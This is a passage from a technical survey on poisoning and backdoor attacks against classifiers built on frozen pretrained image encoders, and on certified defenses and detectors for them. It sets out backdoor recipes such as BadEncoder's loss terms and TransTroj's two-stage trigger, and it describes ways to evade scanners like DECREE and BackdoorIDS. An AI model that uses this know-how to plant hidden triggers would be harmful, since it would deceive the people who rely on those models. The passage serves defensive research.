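On CIFAR-10, with SimCLR features reduced to 128 dimensions, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 label flips, or 0.35% of the training set. It stayed above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, for up to 427 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared smoothed and undefended heads on a task with 1,800 images of dogs and fish, using a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet without any dogs or fish. With at most 23 label flips per test image, their attack changed more than 99% of the undefended classifier's predictions. The smoothed head had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of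 flips.

This certificate covers only changed labels, because the proof keeps the features X fixed. BadNets poison also changes the images, and therefore X and α. The bound does not extend to altered images without a further argument, although Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also covers clean-label attacks, reasoning that giving an image the wrong features is equivalent to giving it the wrong label.

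### Voting among heads trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against altered images by splitting the training set into k separate parts, training one classifier on each, and combining their predictions by vote.

Suppose 100 heads vote on an image, with 70 votes for "dog", 20 for "cat" and 10 for other classes. An attacker who adds one training image changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. The most damaging change turns a "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which narrows the gap of 50 by two. After 24 such changes, "dog" leads by 46 to 44. The 25th produces a tie at 45, which a fixed rule decides in favour of the class with the lower number. The prediction is safe against 25 added images if "dog" has a lower number than "cat", and against 24 otherwise.

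Removing an image also affects one part. Altering an image can affect two, because Levine and Feizi assign images to parts by the sum of their pixel values, so an altered image can move from one part to another. The guarantee for the same vote therefore holds against only 12 altered images. If the attacker can change only labels, the user can assign images to parts without using the labels, and each false label again affects one vote.

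A weakness of the method is that each classifier is trained on little data. Levine and Feizi's variant for label flips reduces this problem by training one self-supervised encoder on all the images and a separate linear head on each part. These are their results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| What each part trains | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
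|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 additions or removals |
| Whole network | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Linear head on SimCLR features | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 label flips |
| Linear head on SimCLR features | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 label flips |
| Linear head on SimCLR features | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 label flips |

When the training set is split into 1,000 parts, each classifier trains on 50 labelled images, about five per class. A linear head on good features still reaches 76% accuracy, while a whole network reaches 23%. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a general rule that would explain this result. If accurate predictions require n clean samples, a training set of N samples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. Under this rule, better features let the training set tolerate more poisoned samples because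 they reduce n.

The extra computation is modest. Levine and Feizi trained each of the 1,000 heads in 20 seconds, which adds up to five and a half hours on a single GPU if trained in sequence. For each prediction, the encoder runs once, and 1,000 linear heads with 512 features and ten classes add about five million multiplications, under 1% of what a ResNet-18 encoder uses for a CIFAR image.

The figure of 392 applies only if the images are clean, because all the heads share an encoder trained on them, and a single altered image could change the encoder and every vote. With a third-party encoder trained on other data, each head depends only on its own part of the training set, and the voting proof covers added, removed and altered images as well as false labels. If that encoder were as good as this one, the guarantee against 392 label flips would become a guarantee against roughly 392 added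 images or 196 altered ones. This is an extrapolation, since Levine and Feizi did not test that combination.

Partition voting also limits the harm from a single extreme sample, such as the very long feature vector in the proof by Peinemann and colleagues, because only one head trains on that sample.

### Exact certificates for linear heads

Partition voting makes the worst-case assumption that one false label is enough to change any head's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many label flips each head can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the overall vote.

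The calculation is simple for two classes if the head is a support vector machine with a very strong penalty on large weights. The sign of Σᵢ yᵢQᵢ determines the prediction, where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and Qᵢ measures the similarity between the test image and training image i. Suppose six labels contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, for a total of 7. Flipping the first label lowers the total by 6, to 1, and flipping the second lowers it to −5. The attacker's best strategy is always to flip the largest contributions first, so this prediction withstands exactly one flip.

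Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 with the SimCLR features of Levine and Feizi. Their proofs concern infinitely wide networks, but the networks they used on CIFAR-10 have no nonlinear function, so the head is still linear in the features. A single head trained on all the data kept nontrivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set. A vote among 1,000 heads can certify at most 500 flips under the worst-case assumption.

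They also question whether the user needs so many parts. With heads trained by regression under a strong penalty, the median certified number of flips among correctly classified images was 219 with ten parts and only 173 with 1,000. The comparison is fair for that type of head, but Levine and Feizi's linear heads had reached 392 with 1,000 parts and the same features. The best number of parts therefore depends on how the user trains the heads. The strong penalty can also lower clean accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it as competitive.

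### Trimmed distances for a few labelled images

Splitting the data works poorly when each class has only five or ten labelled images. For this case, *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) replaces the linear head with a comparison of distances. It measures the distance between the test image's features and those of each training image. Within each class, it discards the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

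Suppose the distances to five dogs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the distances to five cats are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and K′ = 1. The trimmed averages are 3 and 8, so the prediction is "dog". An attacker who replaces one dog image does the most damage by replacing the nearest one with a very distant image. FCert then discards the new distance, which is the largest, and 2, which is the smallest, so the dog average rises to (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. Replacing one cat image can bring the cat average no lower than 7. The prediction is still "dog" even if the attacker does both. Without trimming, a single distant image could raise the dog average without limit.

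*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends FCert to models such as CLIP that also have a text encoder. Its method, LeFCert, adds a term for the distance between the test image and a short text naming the class. It weights this term by a trimmed average of the distances between the class's training images and that text.

The comparison uses CLIP features, with five classes and ten labelled images per class. Each cell gives certified accuracy in percent when the attacker alters none, one and three of the 50 training images.

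| Method | CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | tieredImageNet | CUB200-2011 (bird species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 80 / 76 / 48 | 82 / 76 / 56 | 86 / 78 / 46 |
| Partition voting | 88 / 86 / 60 | 88 / 82 / 66 | 94 / 92 / 66 |
| FCert | 88 / 84 / 72 | 92 / 88 / 70 | 96 / 88 / 66 |
| LeFCert | 98 / 98 / 96 | 98 / 96 / 92 | 96 / 94 / 84 |

At five alterations, when the attacker can control half of one class, certified accuracy drops to zero for all four methods. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so FCert's lead over partition voting at three alterations is six images on CIFAR-FS, two on tieredImageNet and none on the birds. LeFCert's lead is much larger, and in a separate test with 500 CIFAR-FS images, its certified accuracy at four alterations was 90%, compared with 37% for FCert.

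Much of LeFCert's advantage probably comes from the text, which the attacker cannot alter. Zero-shot CLIP, which uses no training images, would therefore be the most informative baseline, but Lai and colleagues did not include it. LeFCert is most useful where the labelled images improve accuracy beyond what the class names alone provide.

A variant of LeFCert certified 48% of tieredImageNet images at seven alterations, but only if each altered image stays within a distance of 0.1 of the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 1/255, the smallest step in 8-bit color, moves it a distance of about 1.5. The variant took about an hour to classify 50 images, while the basic method took less than six seconds.

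### How the guarantees compare with real attacks

Most of the attacks in the experiments used more poison than these certificates cover. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10.

| Guarantee or attack | Samples altered | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Partition voting with whole networks, 50% certified accuracy | 9 additions or removals | 0.02% |
| Random label flips, 50% certified accuracy | 175 labels | 0.35% |
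| Partition voting with linear heads, 50% certified accuracy | 392 labels | 0.8% |
| Adap-Blend, as tested by Sabolić and colleagues | 500 images | 1% |
| BadNets, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 1,250 images | 2.5% |
| BadNets, as tested by Huang and colleagues | 2,500 images | 5% |

An attack outside the certified range may still fail. The proofs allow the attacker to choose the worst possible samples separately for every test image, whereas a backdoor has to work on many images with one set of poison. But outside that range, the user has only experimental evidence.

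Some serious attacks fall within the certified range. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which extends partition voting to generated text, cites earlier work in which backdoors were planted by corrupting 0.01% of the training data. Feature collision can succeed with one poisoned image. But the certificates also shrink on small training sets. If each head needs 50 images, a set of 2,500 images is enough for 50 heads, and even a unanimous vote is certified against only about 12 altered images. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker altered 25 images in a set of that size.

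### Adding a trigger to the test image

A backdoor attacker changes the test image as well as the training data. Partition voting's guarantee holds for triggers of any size, because the user can compute a certificate for the triggered image. But this certificate shows only that a model trained on clean data would have made the same prediction for that image. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the defense works only if the trigger fails against a model trained on clean data.

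A joint certificate removes this condition by covering both changes at once, but it holds only for triggers of limited size. *RAB* (2020), an early attempt, added random noise to the training process. According to Levine and Feizi, its largest certificate for distinguishing two MNIST digits covered a total distortion of two pixels across all 13,007 training images.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a more general method, which combines randomness in training with random noise on the test image. For any outcome B, the method finds numbers ε and δ such that

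P(B without the attack) ≤ e^ε · P(B under the attack) + δ.

Rearranging this gives a lower limit on the probability of B under the attack. The method calculates this limit for two outcomes, "the leading class wins" and "the runner-up does not win". If the two limits add to more than 1, the leading class must still be ahead. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, and combine noise on the test image with either partition voting or DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to each update.

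A simpler bound shows that changed heads and a test-time trigger reduce the same margin. In an example with 100 heads, two classes, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the test image, the leading class receives 90% of the votes on average. Without a trigger, the attacker needs to change 40 heads to produce a tie. A trigger of size 0.5σ can lower the leading class's share to 78% at worst, so the prediction is then certified against only 28 changed heads.

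This protects only against faint triggers. Changing a 2 × 2 patch from black to white moves a colour image by a distance of 3.5 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For that distance to stay below 0.5σ, σ would have to be about 7, and noise of that strength would completely obscure the image. The user would also have to run the encoder on many noisy copies of each test image, which would cancel much of the computation saved by freezing it. *CBD* (2023) criticizes existing certified defenses against backdoors more generally for requiring the attack to be sufficiently weak.

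### The encoder has to be clean

All the guarantees for frozen features assume that the attacker's alterations do not change the encoder. Levine and Feizi train their encoder on unlabelled images that they assume are trustworthy. Wang, Zou and Jia assume that a trusted party trained and shared the encoder, and leave compromised encoders to future work. This assumption can fail even if nobody tampers with the downloaded encoder, for instance if its publisher and the user both collected images from a website that the attacker controls.

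A short argument shows why the certificates offer no protection against a backdoored encoder. Suppose the encoder g maps a dog image x with the trigger to the features of an ordinary cat image z:

g(x with trigger) = g(z).

As in a feature collision, every head must then classify both images the same way. If 95 of 100 heads correctly classify z as a cat and two classify it as a dog, then 95 also classify the triggered dog as a cat. Partition voting certifies this wrong label against 46 added training images, just as it certifies the correct label for z. FCert and the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues also give both images the same certificate, because all the distances in FCert and the weights α in the other method are the same for both.

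The certificate is still mathematically correct, because changing 46 training samples would not change the answer. It compares heads trained on clean and poisoned data, but both use the same encoder, so a backdoor in the encoder affects both equally. A better head makes the problem worse, because a head that recognises cats more reliably gives the attacker's answer a larger certificate. Certified accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal the backdoor.

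## Experiments with backdoored encoders

Certificates for the head offer no protection against an encoder that gives a dog image containing the trigger the features of a cat. Researchers have built close approximations of such an encoder since 2021. In most of their experiments, the labels are correct and nobody interferes with the training of the head, yet the finished classifier has a backdoor. Linear probing requires less trust in the labels but more in the encoder.

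### How a correctly trained head inherits a backdoor

Most of these attacks start from a clean encoder g and produce a modified encoder g′ that gives any image with the trigger nearly the same features as a reference image r, an ordinary picture of the target class. Images without the trigger keep roughly the features they had under g. The user's training images contain no triggers, so their features look normal and the head learns the task as usual. If the head classifies r correctly, it also assigns triggered images to the target class.

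In dataset poisoning, the head must learn to respond to the trigger's shift δ from the poisoned samples. With a backdoored encoder, the shift is roughly g′(r) − g′(x), which moves every triggered image to about the same point, g′(r), so a head trained without the trigger still responds to it. Robust losses, pseudo-labels and neighbour filters cannot help because the training set contains no false labels or misplaced images.

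The match does not have to be exact. Suppose the features have length 1 and s is the cosine similarity between the features of a triggered image and those of r. The two vectors are then √(2(1 − s)) apart, and a linear head gives the triggered image the target label whenever r's lead over every other class j exceeds

‖w_target − w_j‖ · √(2(1 − s)).

The distance is 0.14 for s = 0.99 and 0.45 for s = 0.9, while two perpendicular vectors are 1.41 apart. The attacker can therefore tolerate a looser match if r is an image that the head classifies with a large lead.

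### BadEncoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced the first backdoor attack on self-supervised encoders. The attacker needs the weights of a clean encoder, some unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class, which can come from the web. The attacker has to choose the task and the target class in advance but doesn't need the user's data or control over the head's training.

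The attacker trains g′ to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

L₀ = −average of s(g′(x with trigger), g′(r))

L₁ = −s(g′(r), g(r))

L₂ = −average of s(g′(x), g(x)).

Here s is again the cosine similarity, and the averages are over the unlabelled images x. L₀ pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference image. L₁ keeps the reference image's embedding close to the one the clean encoder gave it, so that a head still classifies it correctly. L₂ does the same for ordinary images, which preserves accuracy.

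Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, then backdoored them with both loss weights set to 1. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels in the corner of a 32 × 32 image, about a tenth of its area. They trained heads with two hidden layers on clean data. Their attack success rate includes test images from the target class, so the rate for a clean encoder is the baseline.

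| Encoder pretrained on | Task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.1% | 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.8% | 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.5% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 12.3% | 98.5% |
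| STL-10 | GTSRB | 76.1% | 76.6% | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 55.4% | 65.6% | 46.1% | 97.6% |

Accuracy changed by about half a point or less except on SVHN, where it rose by about 10 points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the features for that noisy dataset. The baselines on SVHN are high because the target, the digit 1, is also the most common class in the dataset.

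All three loss terms were necessary on the STL-10 task. The attack success rate was 9.5% without L₀, which amounts to no backdoor, and 59.2% without L₁. Removing L₂ lowered accuracy from 76% to 50% and attack success to 9.1%, because the head then misclassified the reference image.

The choice of reference image also mattered. With three different pictures of trucks, the success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, and using all three together gave 99.2%. The third encoder was still harmful. A tenth of the test images were trucks, so with a success rate of 0.2%, nearly all the triggered trucks must have received some other label. The trigger probably sent most images to a wrong class that the attacker had not intended, which the success rate for the intended class does not measure.

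The attacker doesn't need the original pretraining images. When Jia and colleagues modified the CIFAR-10 encoder using 10,000 photographs of food, the attack still succeeded on 98% of STL-10 images, 93% of GTSRB images and 85% of SVHN images. They also report high success rates against an ImageNet encoder from Google and CLIP's image encoder.

Zhang and colleagues tested BadEncoder on the same six combinations with their three-layer head, and it succeeded on 97.6% to 99.6% of images outside the target class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 70.6%, compared with about 85% in their tests with a clean encoder pretrained on STL-10. BadEncoder may reduce accuracy more in some versions than the original experiments suggest, though a user without a clean encoder for comparison would have trouble noticing the loss.

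### Poisoning only the pretraining images

Some attackers poison the pretraining data instead of editing the encoder's weights. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who puts altered images on the web and waits for somebody to collect them for pretraining. This attacker must choose a target category but needs no information about the network or its training.

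Saha and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes, with Rottweilers as the target. They pasted a 50 × 50 pixel patch at random positions onto about 650 Rottweiler photographs, which made up half of that class and 0.5% of the pretraining set. They then trained encoders without labels, froze them, and trained a linear head on a small set of clean labelled images that did not overlap with the poisoned ones.

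The table shows how many of the 4,950 validation images from other classes the head labelled as Rottweilers with the patch added. MoCo v2 and BYOL, like SimCLR, match altered views of an image.

| Pretraining method | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Patched images labelled "Rottweiler", clean encoder | Patched images labelled "Rottweiler", poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
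| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 25 (0.5%) | 458 (9%) |
| BYOL | 60.0% | 62.5% | 32 (0.6%) | 966 (20%) |

These rates are far below BadEncoder's, but the attacker had much less control, and the head was strictly linear. Saha and colleagues think the encoder learns to detect the patch because it looks almost the same in both views of an image, which makes the views easy to match. Since the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder also associates it with them. The attack failed when the patch was visible in only one of the two views, which supports this explanation. It was also ineffective against two older methods that do not match views, but heads on those encoders were only about 20% accurate.

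The experiment's poisoning rate of 0.5% would amount to 710,000 of DINOv2's 142 million pretraining images. An attacker might need far fewer if success depends on the poisoned share of the target category rather than of the whole dataset, but the experiment did not separate the two.

Carlini and Terzis studied backdoors in CLIP at about the same time. An attacker who can write some of CLIP's training captions can use them almost like false labels. CorruptEncoder, a 2024 attack, again poisons only the pretraining data and requires some knowledge of the later task. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its backdoor succeeded 58% of the time against heads trained on clean labels, compared with 36% for the 2021 attack.

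An encoder can therefore learn to detect a trigger even when trained without poisoned labels, which contradicts the second premise of the defensive argument.

### DRUPE and TransTroj

BadEncoder maps all triggered images to nearly the same point in feature space, producing an unusually tight cluster that a defender could look for. DRUPE, a 2024 attack by Tao and colleagues, tries to avoid this by preserving the distribution of the features. Like BadEncoder, it requires pictures of the target class and control over the encoder's weights. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 80% to 98% for DRUPE with frozen ResNet-18 encoders. These were lower than BadEncoder's on all six combinations they tested, so preserving the distribution seems to make the attack somewhat less reliable.

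TransTroj addresses a different weakness, the risk that the user's own training erases the backdoor. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, built it in two stages:

1. Keep the clean encoder fixed and compute a faint pattern over the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels, that moves features towards the average of ten reference images.
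2. Train the encoder to complete the match while leaving the features of ordinary images almost unchanged.

After the first stage, the trigger already resembles the target class in the features of a clean encoder. When the user later trains on genuine pictures of that class, this helps preserve the features the trigger relies on. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, full fine-tuning reduced attack success to 69% on CIFAR-100 and, on the object-photograph collections Caltech 101 and Caltech 256, to 11% and 6%. With the computed pattern, attack success stayed at 99% to 100%.

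The attacker needs the clean weights, the reference images and some unlabelled images; about 10,000 were enough. The attacker does not need to know the later task, as long as it contains the target class. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Wang and colleagues put five into a single ResNet-18, each with its own trigger and target class. After fine-tuning on five different tasks, each backdoor worked on at least 98% of images.

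They also attacked CLIP's image encoder and kept it frozen while training a head. The trigger then worked on every test image of CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256, and accuracy on clean images changed by less than half a point. They call this linear probing, although the head had two hidden layers. A purely linear head would probably inherit the backdoor too, because the encoder gives triggered images nearly the same features as target-class images.

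Zero-shot classification, which had been almost immune to dataset poisoning, gave 100% on all three datasets as well when it used the compromised encoder.

The TransTroj results lack a control. The trigger was computed to change a clean encoder's features, so it might fool some classifiers even without a backdoor. Testing the trigger on heads trained on the clean encoder would show how much the second stage adds.

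### Freezing compared with full fine-tuning

Freezing an encoder preserves any backdoor in it exactly, whereas full fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor. The table compares attack success rates for frozen and fully fine-tuned encoders. The figures for the Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack, come from *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Task | Encoder (partly) frozen | Full fine-tuning | Comparison |
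|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | GTSRB | 99.6% | 5.8% | Separate studies, different ResNet-18 encoders |
| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 9.8% | Separate studies, different ResNet-18 encoders |
| Latent Backdoor | Not stated | 99% | 0% | Some layers frozen, against none |
| TransTroj on CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | Same study |
| TransTroj on CLIP | Caltech 101 | 100% | 98.9% | Same study |
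| TransTroj on CLIP | Caltech 256 | 100% | 99.1% | Same study |

Full fine-tuning therefore works against some older attacks but is nearly useless against TransTroj. Even for BadEncoder, the result depends on the task and network. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought BadEncoder's success rate below 10% in 13 of 18 combinations of network and dataset. On the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, however, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time with a ResNet-18 and 75% with VGG-11, another image network. The backdoor may have survived because that dataset has only 3,680 training images, so 20 passes through it update the weights fewer times than 20 passes through CIFAR-10.

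With a vision transformer, BadEncoder's success rate was below 1% on all six tasks after fine-tuning. It is unclear whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor or the attack had never worked properly on that network. BadEncoder can work on transformers, since Zhang and colleagues measured a 98.8% success rate with a frozen one.

All the fine-tuning in this comparison used correct labels. For a user who trusts neither the encoder nor the labels, unfreezing the encoder may weaken its backdoor, but it also lets false labels create a new one. Fine-tuning is more reasonable for a user with a trusted labelled dataset, but the TransTroj results show that it cannot replace a trustworthy encoder.

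### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

In two attacks published in 2026, the user's training activates the backdoor. The attacker releases a model on which the trigger has almost no effect until the user adapts the model with clean data.

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues simulate fine-tuning in advance. The attacker starts from the current weights θ and takes several training steps on a public dataset to get θ′, an estimate of the weights after fine-tuning. The attacker then adjusts θ and the trigger together so that the trigger works at θ′, accuracy stays high at θ′, and the outputs at θ resemble those of a clean model. Because θ′ is a differentiable function of θ, the attacker can make these adjustments with ordinary gradient descent.

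In the main test, the attacker used only ImageNet, and the user adapted CLIP to another dataset using 16 labelled images per class. Attack success averaged under 1% before adaptation and over 99% afterwards on each of five datasets. Li and colleagues say the attacker needs no knowledge of the later task. But the method requires a target class, so the attacker presumably has to guess at least one class the user will include.

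Poison-then-Hide requires more knowledge, because the attacker must anticipate the type of task and the target class, and collect similar data. The attacker computes a trigger that works on several simulated fine-tuned models, trains the encoder on the expected task together with the backdoor, and finally trains the model to suppress the target label. On a ResNet-50 adapted to classify 45 types of satellite scene, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% before full fine-tuning to 87% afterwards. On CLIP, it rose from 6% to 60%.

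DINOv2 was also vulnerable. After full fine-tuning, the trigger changed the prediction to the target class for about 40% of images from other classes, both on tissue slides from a hospital not used in fine-tuning and on a second satellite dataset. The attack failed when the user's images looked too different from the attacker's. With an encoder backdoored for photographs of house numbers, the attack succeeded on 45% of images from other classes in that task, but on only 0.04% after the user fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits.

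#### Whether a frozen encoder stays inactive

Neither paper tests a user who trains only a head, so the experiments do not establish whether freezing the encoder keeps these backdoors inactive. The low rates before fine-tuning do not answer this question, because they come from the released model with its existing classifier, which linear probing replaces.

The released model classified only 2% of the satellite images correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes. Its 0.01% attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a properly trained head on the same features. *Dormant Backdoor* starts from a working classifier, but its plots of triggered images show the model's output scores rather than the encoder's features.

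If the released encoder's features already contain a consistent trace of the trigger, even one that the released classifier does not use, a new head could respond to that trace without any change to the encoder.

Li and colleagues describe the Latent Backdoor as incomplete in the original model and active once the user builds a new classifier from that model. Jin and colleagues note that the attack relies on some layers remaining frozen. A backdoor can therefore be inactive when the model is released and still activate without full fine-tuning.

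The adaptation methods that change few weights also give some indirect evidence. These are the success rates of *Dormant Backdoor* on Caltech 101:

| What the user trains | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 96.5% |
| LoRA matrices | 99.5% |
| Bias terms only | 95.9% |
| Normalisation layers only | 99.0% |
| Prompts | 94.1% |

Prompt tuning is the method closest to linear probing. If Li and colleagues added prompts only to CLIP's text encoder, the image features stayed fixed, and the 94.1% is strong evidence that freezing the image encoder gives no protection. But prompts can also be added to the image encoder, which changes its features, and they do not specify which kind they used. For Poison-then-Hide, the result closest to linear probing is a single run with LoRA, which trained 2.5% of the weights and also changed the encoder's features. Attack success in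 that run was 55%.

An experiment could settle whether either attack works against users who train only a head: train a linear head on each released encoder with clean labels, then add the trigger. Even if both attacks failed, an attacker could adapt them by including head-only training in the simulations. Jin and colleagues already used some head-only models to compute a trigger in one test, but the success rate they report for that test is not specific to users who train only a head.

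### The same trigger in the encoder and the dataset

A dishonest company that supplies both the encoder and the labelled dataset can plant the same trigger in each. Zhang and colleagues tested this by poisoning 20% of the target class in the user's dataset and training only the head. The table compares the combined attack with the encoder backdoor alone, where all labels were correct.

| Encoder attack | Task | Attack success, encoder only | Attack success, encoder and dataset |
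|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Six combinations | 97.6–99.6% | Over 98% |
| DRUPE | Six combinations | 80.5–98.1% | Over 98% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-10 | 58.5% | About 92% |
| Poisoned pretraining images (2021) | ImageNet-10 | 36.5% | About 87% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | About 53% |
| CTRL | GTSRB | 6.5% | About 26% |

Combining a backdoored encoder with a poisoned dataset made weak encoder attacks much stronger, but the dataset may account for most of the increase. BadNets had reached a 93% success rate on ImageNet-10 with a clean encoder and the same share of poison in the target class. Testing each trigger with only the dataset poisoned would show whether the encoder backdoor adds anything. BadEncoder, however, already worked with the backdoored encoder alone, and the poisoned labels hardly changed the result.

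An attacker who poisons both the encoder and the dataset may still succeed if the user repairs only one of them. Filtering the dataset leaves the encoder backdoor in place, and a cleaned encoder may still represent the trigger well enough for the head to learn it from false labels.

The combination also makes the poison easier to find. With BadEncoder on GTSRB, the 1,960 training images whose loss fell fastest included 401 of about 525 poisoned ones. The same test with BadNets and a clean encoder found none. A backdoored encoder already places the triggered images near the target class, so their false labels are easy to fit. Even so, anti-backdoor learning was not a useful defense, because it eliminated the backdoor only when it isolated at least 15% of the data, and accuracy then fell from 78% to 18%.

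Two attackers acting independently can also both succeed against the same model. In one test on SVHN, the head responded to BadEncoder's trigger on 89% of images and to a separate SIG trigger in the dataset on 94%. When CorruptEncoder was combined with BadNets, the encoder's trigger worked on 35% of images and the dataset's on 83%. Both results are exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder attack is consistently stronger.

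## Checking and cleaning a downloaded encoder

Clean labels and good accuracy do not rule out a backdoor in the encoder, so a user has to examine the encoder itself or the features it produces. Scanners built for finished classifiers are not enough. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested two standard scanners on three classifiers built on an encoder whose backdoor targeted a picture of the digit 1. The scanners found the backdoor in the house-number classifier but missed it in the classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, because neither of those tasks included the digit.

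### Searching the encoder for a trigger

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, needs no labels or classifier. It relies on a side effect of attacks such as BadEncoder, which give all triggered images nearly the same features. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between random CIFAR-10 images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

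DECREE tries to reconstruct the trigger by gradient descent. A mask m determines how much of each pixel to replace with a pattern t:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t.

The search shrinks the mask as far as possible while keeping the average similarity of the altered images' features above 0.99. Any encoder produces similar features when the mask covers most of each image, but a backdoored encoder does so with a much smaller mask. DECREE flags the encoder if the mask's relative size is below 10%.

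To scan an encoder for backdoors with DECREE, the user needs the encoder's weights and some images, which don't have to come from the pretraining set. For example, images from STL-10 worked for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. In a test on 444 encoders, DECREE missed 3 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones.

The test favoured DECREE because it included attacks that used a target image only if they succeeded at least 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues warn that the method may fail on weaker attacks and on triggers that cover the whole image, such as TransTroj's. They also built an attack that escaped detection by pushing the features of triggered images apart, which raised the mask's relative size to 14%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

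False alarms also matter if backdoors are rare. If one public encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor, the error rates in this test would produce about 18 false alarms for every real detection. A flag would then be weak evidence of an attack, though still a reason to investigate the encoder or choose another.

### Screening each image

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, a different team from the one behind the decoupling method, check the incoming images. Their method needs only the test image and access to the encoder. It works as follows:

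1. Divide the image into 256 squares and mask them one after another in random order, stopping at three quarters.
2. Run each partly masked copy through the encoder.
3. Measure the average distance between the features of the first five copies, and multiply it by a constant to get a clustering radius.
4. Group the features of all the copies with that radius. More than one group means that the image probably contains a trigger.

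The features of a clean image change gradually as a mask covers more of it. If an image contains a working trigger, the trigger dominates the features, so they hardly change until the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it. The features then jump to those of the remaining image content.

The next table gives results for three attacks. BadCLIP uses a patch optimised to work on CLIP. Clean accuracy counts every flagged clean image as an error.

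| Attack and encoder | Triggered images detected | Clean images flagged | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |

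In a test on the image-captioning model LLaVA-1.5, BackdoorIDS also detected 97% of images with a trigger spread over the whole picture, a type of trigger that DECREE may miss.

False alarms would make BackdoorIDS hard to use. In the DRUPE test, where one image in 20 had a trigger, it flagged 2,661 images, and 2,138 of them were clean. Triggers would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use, so nearly all flagged images would be clean. The user would have to reject about a fifth of all inputs or have people review them. A larger clustering radius reduces the false alarms but also lets more triggered images through.

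The method also loses much of a frozen encoder's speed, because each prediction requires up to about 190 extra passes. These took 0.03 seconds per image for the ResNet-18 and 0.2 seconds for CLIP on one GPU. On the CLIP vision transformer, detection failed completely at JPEG qualities below 40 out of 100. If a trigger still works at such low quality, an attacker could avoid detection by compressing the image.

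### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

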